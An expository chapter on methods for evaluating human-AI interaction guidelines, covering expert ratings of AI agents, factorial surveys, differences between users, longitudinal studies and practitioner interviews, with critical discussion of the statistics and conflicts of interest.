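Zhu and colleagues rated nine agents against their own 14 principles, spending about an hour and a half on each agent. They published these averages, among others:

| Agent | Use | Average rating (−2 to +2) |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | General | +1.14 |
| Claude Chat | General | +0.64 |
| Claude Code | Programming | +0.43 |
| Ash | Mental health | −0.20 |
| Pine AI | Finance | −0.25 |
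| Consensus | Education | −0.31 |
| Character.ai | Companionship | −0.36 |

The agents did worst on preventing unhealthy dependency, averaging −1.22. They also scored −0.67 on making their role clear at the start and −0.50 on remembering users' goals and values. They did best on the principles that apply during an interaction. Zhu and colleagues conclude that agents in emotionally sensitive or high-stakes settings follow the principles least.

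The three evaluators helped write the principles and used the same inspections to refine the wording. Each entry in the published grid is one evaluator's rating, so changing one rating by one step moves an agent's average by at least 0.07. The difference between Ash and Character.ai is little more than two such steps. The large gap between ChatGPT and Character.ai is harder to dismiss, but independent evaluators should repeat the ratings before anyone treats them as a ranking.

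An average also gives every principle the same weight. An agent that fully followed 13 principles and fully violated dependency prevention would score +1.71, higher than any of the nine. Zhu and colleagues say that some principles, including dependency prevention, should be non-negotiable for agents in sensitive settings. A team can do this by setting a minimum rating for each of those principles, whatever the average.

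### Where experts and users disagree

An inspection can also focus on one guideline. Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026), in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, studied how products collect feedback, the subject of G15. Of the 40 products with generative AI they examined, 8 had no way to give feedback about the AI. They then wrote 11 heuristics for feedback tools and had 24 eBay employees, from designers to lawyers, rate three products each. The scale had four points and no neutral middle, so the employees had to choose a positive or negative rating. Because their expertise varied, they found barriers for disabled users and gaps in privacy notices as well as confusing menus.

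The team tested a prototype with 13 eBay users and learned about issues that the experts had left unresolved. Some experts had worried that a text label beside the thumbs-up and thumbs-down icons would take up too much space, but the label made the icons easier for users to notice. Most users either weren't sure whether they could select more than one problem from a list or wrongly assumed that they couldn't. Some users who had to report a serious harm thought the thumbs were just a simple vote, so they searched the menus instead.

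The same could happen with the assistant's "Wrong day" button. Evaluators who know what it does will find it at once and rate the design highly for correction, while users in a hurry delete the meeting and start again. Even a careful inspection therefore needs to be supplemented with a few sessions with real users.

### Surveys with described products

A team can test a guideline before building anything by describing two versions of a product and asking people which they prefer. *Assessing Human-AI Interaction Early through Factorial Surveys* (Li, Vorvoreanu and colleagues, 2023) reports one such survey for each of the 18 guidelines.

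Each participant read about two fictional products, named Kelso and Ione, that differed in one behaviour. One followed the guideline and the other broke it. Half the participants read that both products worked well most of the time, and the other half that they worked well only sometimes. After each description, participants rated the product on seven-point scales, for example on how far they would feel in control. They then saw both descriptions side by side, explained the difference, chose a product and gave a reason. The researchers randomised the order of the descriptions and which product had which name. (Several people turned out to like the name Kelso.)

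The surveys had 1,300 participants. Two surveys failed, which left 1,155 people in the other 16, and the analysis covered the 1,043 who passed the attention checks. Of these, 87% preferred the product that followed the guideline. The effect sizes in the table are for feeling in control unless otherwise noted.

| Guideline | What differed between the products | Preferred the one that followed it | Effect size |
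|---|---|---|---|
| G9: correction | Whether users could edit a suggested slide layout | 93% | 0.32 |
| G10: in doubt | Whether a text editor offered several words or inserted its best guess | 94% | 0.20 |
| G14: cautious updates | Whether part of a menu adapted or all of it | 81% | 0.09 |
| G18: notice of changes | Whether an email program announced a change in how it sorted mail | 90% | 0.03 |
| G11: explanations | Whether a spreadsheet offered to explain its suggested charts | 98% | 0.14 (trust) |
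| G13: learning | Whether layout suggestions reflected past choices | 82% | 0.17 (usefulness) |

The effect size, called generalised eta squared, estimates how much of the variation in people's ratings comes from following or breaking the guideline. Li and colleagues count values from 0.02 as small, from 0.13 as medium and from 0.26 as large. For a simple comparison of two products, it is

Effect size = (*D*²/4) / (*D*²/4 + *s*²)

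*D* is the gap between the two average ratings, and *s* is the standard deviation of the ratings for each product, a measure of how much people differ. If *s* is 1.5 points, a gap of 2 points gives an effect size of 0.31, a gap of 1.5 points gives 0.20, 1 point gives 0.10 and half a point gives 0.03. These are close to the four values for feeling in control, so the top and bottom values in that column could correspond to gaps of roughly 2 points and half a point on a seven-point scale.

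The tenfold difference between the results for G9 and G18 doesn't measure their relative importance, because each survey described a different feature and the violations were not equally severe. A slide program that forbids any change to a suggested layout is a drastic violation of G9. If it had allowed changes but made the option hard to find in a menu, the effect would probably have been smaller. Li and colleagues warn against comparing guidelines for this reason. The preference figures are also limited because they show how many people chose a product, but not how much they cared. For example, nine in ten wanted notice of changes, but the notice barely affected how much in control they expected to feel.

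The surveys also show why people may dislike a product that follows a guideline. Only 61% preferred the product that followed G4 (show contextually relevant information) by defining acronyms as the user's workplace would. Others wanted to see every definition, or worried about what the program had to read to choose one. People also objected to the products that followed G12 and G13, because of concerns about privacy or seeing fewer options.

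### Why G2 and G16 gave no result

The two failed surveys are among the most useful for designers. In the survey for G2, the guideline on showing users how well a system performs, one product introduced its suggestions with "Here are designs you might like" and the other with "Here are designs you will like." Of the 60 people who passed the attention check, 22 could not tell the products apart. Another 20 noticed the different word but did not take it as a sign of how well the product worked.

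Evaluators in the 2019 inspection had accepted almost the same wording. One cited a music service's phrase "we think you'll like" as a clear application of G2. A product can therefore pass an expert inspection even if most of its users miss or ignore the hedge.

For G16 (convey the consequences of user actions), one product displayed a message after the user clicked "Like" or "Dislike", while in the other the button briefly changed colour. The colour change was meant to violate the guideline, but 47 of 62 people saw it as another way of responding to the click. Some preferred the colour change because the message gave them more information than they wanted.

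Neither problem had shown up in a pilot with five people for each version of a description. The full surveys aimed for at least 65 people each, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a fairly small effect. A team that copies the method should also keep the open-ended question about how the products differ. When Li and colleagues asked people to rate whether a search engine followed G6 (mitigate social biases), only 34% gave the expected answers, but 97% described the difference correctly in their own words.

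### Differences between users

A guideline that helps people on average can help some of them less than others. *Human-AI Interaction for Diverse Humans* (Anderson, Li and colleagues, 2021) reanalysed the answers of 1,016 participants from the 16 successful surveys. The participants had also answered 36 questions about how they approach technology, covering their attitude to risk, confidence with computers, motivation, way of learning and way of processing information. For each style, the study split participants at the median and compared the two halves.

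They found 112 disparities of three kinds. In some cases, following the guideline closed a gap between groups that existed when the product broke it. In others, everyone gave higher ratings when the product followed the guideline, but one group's ratings rose more, which opened a new gap. In the rest, the gap existed in both products. Thirty-three of the disparities involved attitude to risk, and the risk-averse group gave the lower ratings in 30 of those.

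Chance could account for many of the 112 disparities. With 16 surveys, ten ratings, five styles and two products, there were 1,600 possible comparisons, and at the usual 5% level up to about 80 could be significant by chance. The researchers calculated stricter corrected figures but didn't use them to count disparities. The direction of the results is better evidence, because if the disparities were mostly chance, risk-averse people should have given the higher ratings about as often as the lower ones.

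In the test of G11, 61% of those who did not feel in control were risk-averse when the spreadsheet offered no explanation. A button offering an explanation raised the median rating from 4 to 5 out of 7, but nearly all the people who still felt no more in control were risk-averse. Anderson and colleagues suggest that these users may need to see the explanation itself. For the scheduling assistant, that would mean showing Dana's sentence beside the booking instead of behind a "Why?" button. The team should also include cautious people among its testers, because volunteers for a new AI product are likely to be bolder than its eventual users.

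### Preference is not performance

None of these surveys measured whether anyone worked better. Participants in the G11 survey never saw an explanation, but just reading that one was available increased their trust. Yet actual explanations written by AI led people to accept far more wrong facts in the experiment by Irons and colleagues. So G11, the most preferred guideline, can do harm if a team implements it badly.

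Li and colleagues answer that the surveys are for early decisions, when a working prototype would cost too much to build, and don't replace later tests. They also cite research in which attitudes from such surveys predicted behaviour. This is a reasonable defence of the method, and for a guideline such as G9, the feeling of control is part of what the designer wants to achieve. But the defence doesn't justify the paper's broader claim that the results support the guidelines' effectiveness, unless "effective" means only that people expect to like the product.

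The surveys are weakest on errors, which many of the guidelines are about. Most results differed little between products that worked well most of the time and products that worked well only sometimes. Li and colleagues concede that one sentence about mistakes can't reproduce the frustration of experiencing them. The participants were also more favourable to AI than the American public, and about two thirds had some background in computing.

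### Studies of real use

To test whether a guideline improves results, the team can randomly give each user one of two versions that differ in a single behaviour and record what happens. The durations below are suggestions.

| Question | What to log | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Do users catch wrong bookings? (G9, G11) | Errors corrected before confirmation, after it, or never | Four weeks |
| Do they recover missed meetings? (G7) | Requests the assistant passed over, and how many the user then booked | Four weeks |
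| Does it ask at the right moments? (G10) | Questions answered, ignored or followed by a correction | Four weeks |
| Does an update disrupt habits? (G14, G18) | Corrections per 100 suggestions | Four weeks on each side of the update |
| Do users lose skill or vigilance? | Results of short tests without the assistant and with planted errors | At least three months, with three or more measurements |

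The log doesn't show which bookings were wrong if nobody corrected them, so somebody has to compare a sample of bookings with the original messages, with the users' permission.

Errors are rare for any one person, so the study needs many users. Suppose each version has 200 users, each user receives ten suggestions a week, and 3% of suggestions are wrong. In four weeks, each group will see about 240 errors. If users catch roughly half of them, chance alone could make the share of errors caught differ between the groups by about 9 percentage points. The study could detect an improvement from 50% to 65%, but probably not one from 50% to 55%.

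Recent studies show that a single test session can miss changes in how people see and use an AI system. *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (2025) followed students who used a coding assistant. Trust fell for 17% of them after immediate use and for 37% after extended use. In *Tailored to you* (2026), people who used chatbots over several sessions found them increasingly competent and useful, felt closer to them and disclosed more to them. Ratings of competence and closeness rose in every group, whether or not the chatbot was personalised, so a team that tested only a personalised version might have credited the personalisation with the whole increase.

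Effects on dependence may take longer to appear. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) measured 114 people three times over more than a year. Their average rating of their own dependence on AI rose from 6.01 to 6.33 and then to 6.87. The first increase could have been chance, so a study that ended there would have been inconclusive. In the later part of the study, people's positive and negative attitudes to AI both weakened, so a satisfaction survey could have been misleading. Because the study had no comparison group, it can't separate the effect of using AI from other changes over that period, such as better products.

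Short studies with many dropouts can give false reassurance. In *DR. INFO at the Point of Care* (2026), 28 physicians kept a diary while using an AI clinical assistant for five days. Ratings did not change significantly over time, but the test included only the ten physicians who filled in the diary every day. Ten people are too few to rule out a change, and the others may have had a different experience. A team can lose fewer participants by logging behaviour automatically and asking a few questions once a week.

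Logging how people rely on an AI system, even over a long period, doesn't measure their own ability. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) points out that longer studies have mostly examined whether people rely on AI appropriately, not whether they can still reason well without it. The last row of the table therefore calls for separate tests of ability.

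### How practitioners use the guidelines

Companies seem to use guidelines to persuade and teach at least as much as to test designs. For *Investigating How Practitioners Use Human-AI Guidelines* (2023), Yildirim, Pushkarna and colleagues interviewed 31 designers, researchers and product managers from 23 teams about Google's People + AI Guidebook. Some had turned its chapters into courses for colleagues. Eleven of the teams had written their own guidance, usually because they wanted examples from their own field, and used the Guidebook as a benchmark. Others cited it to win arguments, since a recommendation tied to a published principle sounded less like personal taste.

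Most of the people interviewed had discovered problems during testing or after launch, but many wanted help much earlier, when deciding what to build. On one search product, data scientists worked on predicting when the last result would load, until user research showed that people cared only about the first three. That feature could still have passed an inspection against all 18 guidelines.

Several participants found it hard to measure what the guidelines had achieved. They mostly relied on adoption, satisfaction, engagement and completed tasks, and one wanted to know what counts as "good enough" for launch. The participants' positive opinion of the Guidebook is weak evidence, because the study recruited only people who had used it, and all of them had become advocates for it.

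Guidelines can also fail because of how a company divides its work. *Human-AI Guidelines in Practice* (2022) reports interviews with 21 practitioners in 14 organisations. Designers often received a finished model and had to fit an interface around it, while engineers received detailed interface plans that the model could not support. One designer was surprised that nobody had invited the design team to help label the training data. In that situation, a designer can write the question "Which Sam?" but has no say over how unsure the model must be before the user sees the question. An inspection of G10 should therefore include the engineer who sets that threshold.

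### Are the guidelines too vague to test?

*Human-AI Guidelines in Practice* concludes that existing guidelines cover what to do but not how designers and engineers should do it together. Frik and colleagues make a similar complaint about Microsoft's advice on G15. The advice warns that users may not realise they can give feedback, but doesn't specify which buttons or labels would make this clear.

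Zhu and colleagues agree that principles alone are insufficient, but argue that a team can use them to decide what to measure. For shared control, evaluators can check whether users can inspect, interrupt, override and redirect the agent. For unhealthy dependency, they can look for features that encourage it and for users who rely on the agent when they shouldn't.

This reply works if the team writes down a condition for passing before it starts. People can disagree about whether a design meets "Support efficient correction", but a team can test whether nine in ten users correct a wrong day within 15 seconds, and whether the invitation then shows the new day. The team has to judge what the numbers should be, because a calendar and a medical record need different ones and no general guideline could cover both. Teams would still need to test even if the rules were more detailed. In the eBay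 study, users always noticed the thumbs icons when they were below the AI's output, but some missed them when they were on top of an image.

### Companies that test their own rules

Much of this evidence comes from people with a stake in the result. Microsoft employees wrote the 18 guidelines and recruited the 49 practitioners through internal mailing lists, and three of the four researchers behind the 18 surveys worked at Microsoft. Two members of Yildirim's team had helped develop the Guidebook, and 16 of the 31 people interviewed worked at Google. The experts in the study by Frik and colleagues rated their own company's products alongside its competitors'. The same problem occurs outside companies, as in the ratings of nine agents.

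Amershi and colleagues reply that 11 of their 49 participants were university interns, that the others had learned usability methods partly elsewhere, and that company values are unlikely to affect whether a sentence seems clear. Yildirim and colleagues say that the two people involved in the Guidebook did not conduct the interviews. Microsoft also deserves credit for publishing its tests. When Wright and colleagues compared the three companies' guidelines in 2020, only Microsoft had explained how it developed and evaluated its set.

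These replies are about who took part, but the researchers' own choices could matter more. In the surveys, the same team wrote both the product that followed each guideline and the product that broke it, and a clumsy violation makes any guideline look good. However, the team also published two failed surveys and a guideline that 39% of people voted against, which it probably would not have done if it were only promoting its guidelines.

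The best remedy is for outsiders to repeat the tests with violations taken from real products. A team testing its own assistant can do something similar on a small scale. Someone outside the project can choose the test messages, and the evaluators can rate the old and new designs without knowing which is which.
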